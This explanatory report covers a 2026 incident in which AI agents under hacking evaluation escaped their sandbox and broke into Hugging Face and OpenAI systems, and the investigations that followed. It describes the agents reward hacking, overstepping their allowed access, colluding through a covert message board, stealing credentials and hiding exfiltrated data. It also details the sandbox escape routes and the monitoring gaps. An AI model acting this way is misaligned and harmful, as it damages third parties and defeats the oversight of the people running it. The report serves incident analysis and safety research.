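# The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, and the METR–Redwood Research investigation

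## The test, the models and the organisations involved

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. They were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents wrote to one another on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents had run their own commands on dozens of its servers.

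A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is one run of a model with a task and tools, typically a command line. It reasons in writing, issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. Each command is a tool call. The written reasoning is called the chain of thought, and it often reads like rough notes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary." The transcript is the full record of a run, with the reasoning, tool calls and results in order. For the July agents, a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

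### A hacking test from start to finish

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark, or standard set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. Wang, Schiller and colleagues had published it in May 2026 in a paper titled *ExploitGym*. Academics at Berkeley, two other American universities and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy designed it. Co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the design, arranged access to their companies' models and helped to run some of the trials. The benchmark has 898 tasks, all built on real flaws that the software's developers had already repaired: 520 in ordinary programs such as media and encryption software, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

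ExploitGym tests a narrower skill than hacking in general. The task gives the agent a flaw, and the agent has to turn it into a working break-in.

For example, the target of a task might be a program that unpacks compressed audio files. The agent receives the program's source code, a short description of a known flaw, and a small file that triggers the flaw, perhaps by making the program write a few bytes to memory it should not touch. The agent does not normally receive the developers' fix, which would reveal the cause. A live copy of the program runs on a separate machine, under an account with very few rights. That machine also holds the flag, a secret string that the account cannot read. The agent may send the target as many files as it likes and reset it when it breaks. Its job is to modify the original file step by step until it makes the program run the agent's own commands with rights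 the agent should not have. It can then read the flag and submit it.

In Wang and colleagues' design, the scorer then makes two checks to decide whether the agent passed. It compares the submitted flag with the true one, and it has another AI model read the transcript to judge whether the agent got in through the specified flaw. In the published trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of those runs counted as successes. In the other 90, the model had broken in some other way, often through a more powerful flaw that it found while studying the assigned one. Wang and colleagues regard such detours as a sign of capability in their own right, but leave them out of the main score so that they can compare models on the same flaw. The judging seems sound. On 58 runs that human experts had also labelled, one judge model agreed with the experts every time and another agreed on 56.

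OpenAI's version of the test left out the second check, so any correct flag would pass, however the agent had obtained it. But the agents had been told in their instructions that any route except the specified flaw would fail, and agents on the message board had read the description of the judge in the ExploitGym paper. They therefore spent days trying to deceive a judge that this version did not include, although many of them already had a flag that would have passed.

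Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers put the share at about 30 to 40%. A file that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, but many bugs cannot be exploited. The agent that started the message board had been given one of these impossible tasks. The faulty part of its target program produced output that the rest of the program discarded, so an attacker gained nothing by corrupting it. Such tasks are hard to weed out in advance, because the only sure sign that a flaw is exploitable is a working exploit, and even experts can fail to write one. Wang and colleagues had no complete set of solutions to check their tasks against, and they list flaws that cannot be exploited among the benchmark's limitations. They also saw an advantage in the missing solutions, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that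 is not in circulation.

An agent with an impossible task can give up or look for another way to get a passing score. Researchers call the latter reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives a numerical reward for success, so that whatever earned the reward becomes more likely. OpenAI gives an old example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle round collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. On ExploitGym, reward hacking could mean looking up a solution online, working out the flag without breaking into anything, or tampering with the scorer.

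### Why the safeguards were off, and what the sandbox was for

ExploitGym tests a model on tasks that OpenAI's public products are supposed to block. Those products use classifiers, separate programs that stop a conversation when they detect a dangerous request. The test measures very little about the model when the classifiers are on. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default classifiers back on for GPT-5.5, they stopped 88.2% of runs before the agent made any tool calls, and none of the remaining runs attempted an exploit. OpenAI therefore runs the test without classifiers to estimate the most a model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, and to decide what safeguards the model needs before release.

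A model may still refuse tasks when its filters are switched off, because of what it learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks in the published trials. In July, though, OpenAI had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking work. According to its technical report, the models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that accompany its products. There are good reasons to test this way, but it means that only the test environment's isolation contains a model that is trying as hard as it can to break into software.

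OpenAI ran ExploitGym in a sandbox. Each run had its own container, a sealed-off virtual computer with a command line, the Python programming language and other ordinary tools. OpenAI controlled the container's network connections from outside the container. The agents were not supposed to have direct internet access or any contact with one another.

The agents did need to install software. Most programs depend on packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public collections on the internet, and an agent that cannot install them is badly limited as a programmer. OpenAI therefore ran its own package server inside the research network, using a product called Artifactory from the company JFrog. When a sandbox requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from the internet if necessary and kept a copy for later requests. This made installation more reliable and meant that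 the sandboxes did not have to contact outside sites directly.

The sandboxes shared one Artifactory server, so every agent could reach a machine that was connected to the internet. Agents could also find traces of one another's activity there because, as Wijk and colleagues point out, Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. They used the server to exchange messages and to get out of their sandboxes. From 7 July onwards, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many with time budgets that lasted for days, whereas most of the published trials allowed two hours.

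### The two models

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has never released. METR and Redwood call it "HPIM", for "highly-persistent internal model", in their report, and OpenAI calls it "IM1" in its blog post. OpenAI says the model was similar in scale to its public flagship at the time and was trained for persistence and collaboration among agents, among other things. Only a small number of staff used it.

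In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this model "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like the next product. A week later the company added that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues understood that it was not a "helpful-only" model, one trained to comply with any request, and that nobody had built it to misbehave for an experiment. If either had been true, the attack would have been much less surprising. Outsiders know little else about the model, because OpenAI removed some details of its training and use from Wijk and colleagues' report as trade secrets.

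The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models that OpenAI was releasing that summer. A small group of trusted partners had access to it from 26 June. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the wider launch, is dated 9 July, the day after the message board appeared. OpenAI rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity capability on its internal risk scale. The Sol agents in the attack ran on the same model that customers could soon use, but without the classifiers and some of the other safeguards.

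### The three organisations

Hugging Face runs a website where developers and companies share AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. Some of this material is public and some is private. Hugging Face's servers open and process the datasets that users upload. The agents guessed that the site might hold material related to ExploitGym.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI models can do without human help and whether they could cause serious harm. Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis but no payment.

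Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, studies how to keep AI systems safe. It is best known for its work on "AI control", which means finding ways to use a model safely even if it is working against the people in charge of it. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, was the third investigator.

### How the public found out

The story came out in pieces over six weeks.

- 16 July: Hugging Face, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. It did not know which model was responsible.
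- 21 July: OpenAI admitted that the models were its own and that the attack had happened during a test of their hacking ability.
- 27 July: Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the intrusion. It concluded, in a summary quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, that the whole thing was an attempt to cheat on the test, and noted that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running it.
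- 5 August: Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. SC Media (2026) reported their two main revelations, the message board and an earlier, similar incident inside OpenAI. Wallace is also one of the ExploitGym paper's co-authors.
- 26 August: OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, which traced the trouble back to training runs in May and set out planned repairs.
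- 26 August: METR and Redwood Research released their own analysis, 91 pages long by the count in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It was the first outside reading of the agents' messages and reasoning, and it found that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers.

The two August reports cover different periods. Wijk and colleagues focused almost entirely on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's account of anything outside the agreed dates. The evidence for what happened in May and June, and for how OpenAI noticed the attack, comes from OpenAI itself.

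## Earlier warnings and late detection in OpenAI's system logs

OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes on Artifactory two months before they attacked Hugging Face, and some OpenAI staff had seen them do it. OpenAI's August technical report ends with a table of events timed to the minute. All times below are UTC.

### May and June

The oldest trace is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April, which OpenAI lists without explanation. The next events come from a training run for an experimental model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a video of the Black Hat talk, dates the start of that run to 7 May. A day later, an agent got a spreadsheet task that required files in Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files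 and failed, but wrote a file to the server in the process.

On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that its task did not include. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, although it wrote "but likely no" about the idea in its chain of thought. It left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. They could do this without hacking anything because the shared login OpenAI had given them to install packages also let them write files.

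By 26 May agents had gotten online by making Artifactory, which had an internet connection, send requests to outside sites for them. They relied partly on tips from other agents' notes. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) quotes Eric Wallace of OpenAI, who described this pattern at Black Hat, saying that once one model has found a way in, "it can leave the door open for other agents".

On the same day, agents in unrelated research, which had limited web access through a separate OpenAI service, found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had accidentally exposed. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a small relay there for passing on web requests. This happened more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI has no evidence that it led to the July attack.

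Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. It also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whether it told anyone.

According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI started training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, evidently the one that later led the attack. The model had access to Artifactory and to the notes earlier models had left there. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory's handling of logins to make themselves administrators. One agent wrote "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?", referring to the low-privilege login "reader". Within about 20 minutes, agents had created two administrator accounts.

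Wijk and colleagues later read the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained this access. It shows the agent finding the message board and concluding that agents with different tasks were helping one another.

### The alarms of 27 June and 5 July

OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 27 June because something in the research network was probing for open connections. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network, much as they did again in July. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

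The run continued, and on 29 June agents ran their first confirmed commands on the Artifactory server itself. OpenAI does not say whether the staff who handled the alert knew that agents had become administrators the evening before.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use caused the server to fail. Staff trying to restore it the next day noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50. They found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and software that could run commands on the server. OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A new server was running by 01:16 on 6 July.

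With the rebuild, OpenAI stopped giving new research runs the shared login, blocked the part of Artifactory through which agents had become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. The old messages disappeared only as a side effect of starting with a fresh server.

The controls seemed to work at first, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July an agent opened the public bug tracker of the Chromium browser project. The earliest transcript that Wijk and colleagues received began only about three hours earlier.

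The agents got back online so quickly because the rebuild had mainly closed their route to administrator rights, which they did not need to use the internet. Artifactory still had its own internet connection, and agents could still send it some requests without the shared login. They found a weakness similar to the one in May, which again let them use the server as a go-between. Later that day, they started a new message board.

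The research model had also been in training while the first board and the first route to the internet existed. It would have kept anything it learned from using the notes, even after a fresh server removed them.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed at the time that it had fixed the problem. That is understandable if staff thought this was an ordinary server break-in, where the normal response is to patch the vulnerability and change the passwords. But the new server again served large numbers of agents at once, many of which had impossible tasks and days to spend on them.

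### The break-in at OpenAI

While hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, others attacked OpenAI's research network. OpenAI treats this as a separate chain of events that did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

On 9 July an agent got Artifactory to store a doctored copy of a test program under the name of the genuine one. If OpenAI's systems had started a target from that copy, the agent would have controlled the machine it was supposed to break into. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the copy. On 13 July agents took over Artifactory again, through a different unknown flaw. They stole the secret key the server used to sign logins, which let them forge administrator logins at will. They also left the key and the code for using it in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read.

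On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these leftovers and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier break-in. This second model was not intended for release either. It belonged to the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned model, but had different late-stage training.

OpenAI's security software raised an alert at 12:03 that day about unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Much of the worst damage came afterwards:

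- By 14:43 agents had stolen more credentials and used them to read 956 stored passwords and keys. Among these were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.
- At 15:59 agents broke out of Artifactory's container and took control of the machine underneath, through a publicly known flaw in Linux.
- At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account on Artifactory.
- At 17:34 an agent captured a flag by exploiting the flaw it had been told to exploit.
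- At 17:37 staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs.

It had taken them more than five and a half hours. By then, agents had full control of a cluster, a group of machines that OpenAI managed as one system. They had also created new network entry points that may have exposed part of the cluster to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products.

### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

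After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The August report dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison, relying on the Black Hat talk, dates it to the 16th. ExploitGym was still running at OpenAI at the time.

The alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to an account at another company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where the agents had been storing stolen material. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day.

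*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists among the August report's main findings that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the attack. OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out if other agents had not gone on to break into the company.

### Containment

In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that carried the message board. They blocked ExploitGym from running and began to rebuild the compromised cluster. OpenAI moved its research sandboxes into small virtual machines, which separate a program from its host more strictly than containers do, and at first blocked all their outgoing connections. It then removed Artifactory from this research environment entirely, whereas on 6 July it had only replaced the server.

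Shutting down the internal research model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work on its family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. The August report does not explain what training or use remained after the 23rd. On 28 July the company announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. On the 29th staff shut down another saved version from the same family, which they had missed and was still handling a little traffic.

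### Missed chances

In the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post published with it, OpenAI wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings had contributed to the incident.

The main failure seems to have been that people who had seen the message board did not get that information to those deciding how to respond. A team saw the board in late May, and on-call staff identified it on 27 June. OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. They knew that agents had taken over a server, but apparently did not know that the agents had been working together, which on-call staff had established eight days earlier.

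Stopping the run on 27 June might have kept the takeover from getting worse and perhaps prevented the outage. That alone would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from runs that OpenAI launched after the rebuild. The restart on 7 July looks like the more important decision. Anyone who knew about the board at that point had reason to ask how agents in separate sandboxes came to share a break-in method, and whether they should share a server at all. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI approved the restart that day, but neither investigation identifies who approved it or what they had been told.

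On 17 July, OpenAI had another chance to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. It had by then read that autonomous agents were responsible, and three weeks earlier its staff had caught agents using a server to reach other parts of OpenAI's network. The August report does not say whether anyone considered a connection before 20 July.

OpenAI also says it did not run its monitors, AI systems that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on these tests. The company found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this kind of behaviour in mind, so the developers already knew what the system needed to detect. Staff might also not have acted on the alert. An alert on 27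 June led them to the message board, but they let the run continue.

OpenAI does not give the reasons for the advice of 27 June. Wijk and colleagues could not supply them because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation process. OpenAI says its report covers only technical lessons and that a separate review of how it responds to such incidents is continuing. Forlini notes that OpenAI also omits the exact prompt it gave the agents.

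### What changed between July and August

OpenAI's first public account, a statement of 21 July with updates on the 28th and 29th, was much narrower than its August report.

| Subject | July statement and updates | August report |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | The ExploitGym test | Notes and internet access in May, administrator access in June |
| Earlier alarms | None mentioned | 27 June and 5 July, as well as the sighting in late May |
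| Route to the internet | 21 July: through the research network to a machine with internet access. 28 July: through a flaw in Artifactory | Through Artifactory itself, from 8 July |
| Discovery | By OpenAI's security team, "internally" | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, then a match with Hugging Face's findings |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype; none "planned for upcoming release" took part in exploiting Hugging Face | The same two at Hugging Face, and a relative of Astra in the break-in at OpenAI |

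Some of the changes are normal for an investigation that had just begun. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. But OpenAI could have known about the outage without a long investigation, because its staff had opened a security incident over the same server 16 days before the first statement.

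OpenAI's July wording about the discovery was misleading. Directly after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had discovered the later break-in at OpenAI, and it recognised the earlier one only with Hugging Face's help. The sentence about upcoming models was accurate, but it covered only the attack on Hugging Face. The August report does not specify when staff worked out that a model related to Astra had broken into OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI may not yet have known this on 28 July.

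The public first heard about the events of May and June and the outage in a talk at Black Hat on 5 August. Reports on the talk from Axios, SC Media and Willison mention neither the sighting in late May nor the decision to let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI reported both three weeks later.

### What the logs can prove

SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reported that in early August OpenAI was using AI to help search more than 7 billion logs. Logs are good evidence that a request or a login happened and when, and they are stronger evidence when someone else's records agree. The case that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is very strong because both companies had found the same credentials and the same storage account before they compared their findings.

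Log entries do not usually show why an agent took an action. OpenAI's table lists the first write to the new message board at 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning of the agent that started the board, put that agent's first message at around 23:00, about seven hours after it discovered that it could create folders on the server. The 16:01 entry was therefore probably one of the agent's experiments, made before it thought of writing to anyone.

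OpenAI's statement that no system ran the doctored test program is harder to prove from logs than a claim that something did happen, because it depends on complete records, and agents had administrator rights on some of the machines involved. OpenAI's table has no entries between the morning of 13 July and midday on 19 July, although its blog post describes agents attacking the internal network throughout that period. According to the table, someone deleted several things that agents had created on the cluster at 17:11 on 19 July. OpenAI does not say who, but its staff did not begin to stop the runs until 26 minutes later.

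Outsiders have been able to check only part of the record. Wijk and colleagues saw a single transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July and no board messages from the ten days before it. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from that period. They studied the later message board from a copy that OpenAI made on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter the board. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. However, they did not have the transcripts from 19 July, when such tampering would have been easiest.

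Server logs also cannot show what OpenAI's leaders understood when they let testing resume. That evidence would be in staff messages and incident notes from 27 June to 7 July, but OpenAI's report includes none of them.

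## The attack and its damage in Hugging Face's forensic record

Hugging Face investigated the attack, but for the first week its staff did not know whose agents were responsible. The fullest account of their findings is the company's technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

### How Hugging Face recovered the attackers' actions

Much of the evidence came from the sandbox where the agents ran the attack, which belonged to neither company. Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while shutting the agents out. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it matched these logs to individual commands and to answers the agents had submitted to the test, then compared them with its own records of server activity.

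Many of the files were unreadable at first because the agents had compressed, encrypted and split them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs revealed only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the analysts found after working out the encryption key.

Hugging Face's replay of the attack, an animation published alongside the timeline, puts the total at 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. noze gives the count for each day:

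| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up the outside sandbox and channels for sending commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Scouting |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into production servers and spreading from there |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and reaching the source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

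Nearly 5,000 of these actions came before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the 17,613 actions failed or led nowhere. The total is a minimum because the company retrieved only some of the logs from the outside sandbox.

### From leaked logins to control of clusters

The agents started with credentials that Hugging Face users had leaked by accident. OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset on the site. The agent checked that the accounts could upload files, then posted the credentials on the message board for other agents to use.

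The agents could reach Hugging Face's production servers just by uploading a file, because those servers open users' datasets. Programs called workers prepare the website's preview of a dataset's first rows. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker read some of its own files and return them as if they were rows of data. The files contained passwords and keys for Hugging Face's production environment. According to noze, Hugging Face's safeguard checked which web addresses a dataset pointed to, but not whether it pointed to files on the worker.

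At this stage the agents could read secrets but could not run anything on Hugging Face's machines. Agents in other test runs repeated the method and shared a stolen production credential on the message board. An agent in one run used that credential to get keys to Hugging Face's cloud storage. It could not receive the reply directly, so it used a public screenshot service to capture the reply, then read the keys from the image.

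A second flaw in the handling of datasets let agents run their own commands. One agent confirmed that the flaw worked and stopped there. Another used it later the same day, in what OpenAI says is the first known case of one of its agents running commands on Hugging Face's systems. An agent running on the internal research model then wrote a small control program and installed it on the workers. Every few seconds, the workers picked up instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and left the results there.

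The agents sent commands and stolen files through public datasets, text-sharing sites and more than a hundred throwaway addresses on a service that developers use to inspect web requests. They never set up a server of their own. Security tools often block traffic to addresses with a bad reputation, so they were less likely to block these services, which had good reputations.

According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents had full control of a production machine by 19:53 UTC on 11 July and then ran self-restarting programs on eleven machines. At 21:23 they joined one of these machines to the company's private network, using a key they had obtained during the attack. At 22:43 they used another stolen credential to become administrators of several internal clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly given the account behind that credential far more permissions than it needed.

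OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code in a single worker to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. On 12 July they started their own programs in more clusters and copied out more production secrets. They also forged a login with one of Hugging Face's signing keys and used it to download a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, another benchmark of hacking tasks. By 13 July they had reached Hugging Face's source code.

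Hugging Face considered the individual weaknesses unremarkable. In its conclusions, which skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces at length, the company writes that a capable human attacker could have found and used them too. It lists unsafe handling of datasets, overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long. The agents stood out for how many paths they tried and how quickly they replaced the ones that failed. They made much of their progress inside the company by using valid keys they had found, which is faster and harder to notice than breaking into each new system.

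### The damage

OpenAI's August report contains the fullest public list of what the agents reached:

- They ran commands on 41 production workers. A worker is one running copy of a program, and several can share a machine, so this does not mean 41 separate machines.
- They gained full control of at least one production machine.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They took production credentials, including some for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging platform.
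- They obtained limited internal data, including some results from the database behind the dataset previews.

The agents also got into private material that customers had stored on the site, which Hugging Face says was limited to five datasets. In the version of the timeline that skybrian quotes, the company wrote that these datasets held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym tasks. In the version Schneier quoted on 3 August, it wrote only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the two benchmarks. The later wording is safer to rely on. According to Hugging Face, the only other customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on the dataset server.

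OpenAI describes some of the private data in more detail. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing AI models, and another copied a small number of private rows into a public dataset. An agent also encrypted a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. All of this data may have come from the five datasets that Hugging Face counts.

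#### What the agents left unchanged

Hugging Face reports that the agents did not affect its customers' other models, datasets and hosted apps, or the software packages it publishes. It also found that the agents read the dataset server's database but did not change it or copy it in bulk.

The evidence for some of these statements is stronger than for others. Hugging Face compared digital fingerprints of its published packages and container images with those of the genuine versions, and they matched. This is direct evidence that the published files were genuine when the company checked. The statement about bulk copying relies on network traffic records, which are good at ruling out a large transfer but could easily miss a small one. The agents' control program did make small transfers, sending back some database results.

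Hugging Face had been more tentative on 16 July, when it wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets. Its staff had shut the agents out only three days earlier and were still working out whether the attack had affected customer data. The later timeline could be firmer because the analysts had by then deciphered most of the agents' files and listed the credentials the agents had taken.

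Hugging Face and OpenAI give different accounts of what happened to Hugging Face's source code, probably because Hugging Face was describing the code as it stood after the attack and OpenAI was describing everything the agents had done to it along the way. noze's summary of the timeline says Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had permission to change its code but found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI says that agents modified a private repository on 13 July. They opened a draft proposal to change the code, which set off Hugging Face's automatic tests and made those tests contact an outside address. The proposal was then closed and its branch deleted before anything reached the main code. Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, a security company's analysis of the timeline, says that the agents' access produced no change that shipped, which fits both accounts.

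In September, outside researchers found evidence that Hugging Face had not known was public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how agents had hidden pieces of code and data in almost a million shortened web links, each leading to the next. The researchers followed these chains and reassembled more than 80,000 files. Some contained Hugging Face access keys, which the company had cancelled in July. The researchers also found that agents had searched the company's internal Slack for information about their test. In August, OpenAI had mentioned access to Hugging Face's messaging platform, but not the searches.

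Hugging Face told the researchers that the files duplicated ones it already had. It knew the agents had used link shorteners but had not known about this list of links, which had stayed online for more than two months. Its reconstruction of what the agents did therefore seems to have held up well, but it knew less about where they had left the material they took.

### Other companies' services

The agents ran the attack from a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The customer had put a CyberGym application online that let anyone run code without logging in. OpenAI says an agent used the application to take full control of the customer's container. The first command Hugging Face recovered from this stage dates from 04:01 UTC on 9 July.

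The agents used the container to run attack code and to relay requests that they could not send directly from OpenAI's network. In a statement to Reuters that Willison reproduces, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that its platform was not compromised, and OpenAI agrees. The flaw was in what the customer had put online, and the agents did not need to break through the barriers between Modal's customers.

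OpenAI calls the other outside service Organization 1. By 9 July the agents had a login that one of the company's users had accidentally made public. They used the account until 13 July to store stolen credentials, replies from Hugging Face's systems and code for attacks, including the attack on OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agents affected Organization 1 beyond this account.

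### How Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack

In its first announcement, Hugging Face credited AI with detecting the break-in. The company uses language models to sort through security alerts, and it said the models had connected several signals that together pointed to an intrusion.

The 27 July timeline is compatible with the first account but less flattering, because it includes a delay that the first account left out. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools noticed parts of the attack while it was happening, but the alerts did not get the high priority they should have had. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the AI system connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call.

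SANS, a security training organisation, points out that the agents were hard to spot because each of their early probes looked too minor to pass on to a person. They also broke in on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend helped them go unnoticed.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, and the last action it recovered is from 14:14 UTC that day. It then closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also blocked a way for programs on its servers to obtain cloud credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police.

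#### Why the analysts switched to an open-weight model

Hugging Face also used AI for the investigation, because its staff could not realistically review more than 17,000 events by hand. They first tried leading commercial models, which run on the developers' servers. The analysis required sending these models large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. noze reports that the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and that they did not distinguish between analysing an attack and carrying one out.

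The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they could download and run on their own machines. No outside company could block their requests, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed inside Hugging Face. The model helped them decipher the agents' files, put events in order and list the credentials that the company had to replace. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

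Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because its business is built on sharing them. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued for them in Fortune (2026) on 20 July, saying that attackers ignore safeguards and that defenders need the same abilities. In its own disclosure, the company gave narrower advice, which was that other organisations should choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. It said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The advice is sound even if Delangue is wrong about open models in general, because a filter that checks only the text of a request cannot easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

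Using AI to read the logs can also introduce errors. SANS notes that the logs were full of the agents' musings and of benchmark code that looked like real malicious software. A model could mistake some of this for an attack on Hugging Face, or dismiss a real attack as part of the test. When the timeline came out, noze pointed out that no independent forensic team had confirmed it. OpenAI's logs and the links found in September have since supported the timeline's main findings.

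### Where the two companies' records differ

Most of the differences over dates come from where each company starts counting. Hugging Face first wrote that the attackers had moved through its systems "over a weekend". According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later corrected the wording of its timeline to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own infrastructure. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when its agents got online, because it could see what happened before they reached the outside sandbox. The 13 hours in OpenAI's report cover only the agents' progress from one worker to control of several clusters.

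The two companies' accounts also differ in smaller ways. Hugging Face reports that the agents became administrators of several clusters at 22:43 on 11 July. OpenAI puts what appears to be the same step at around midnight. OpenAI also describes administrator-level access to one cluster and a powerful program in a second, although elsewhere in its report it describes control across several. Which description is right partly determines how much of Hugging Face's network the agents could have damaged.

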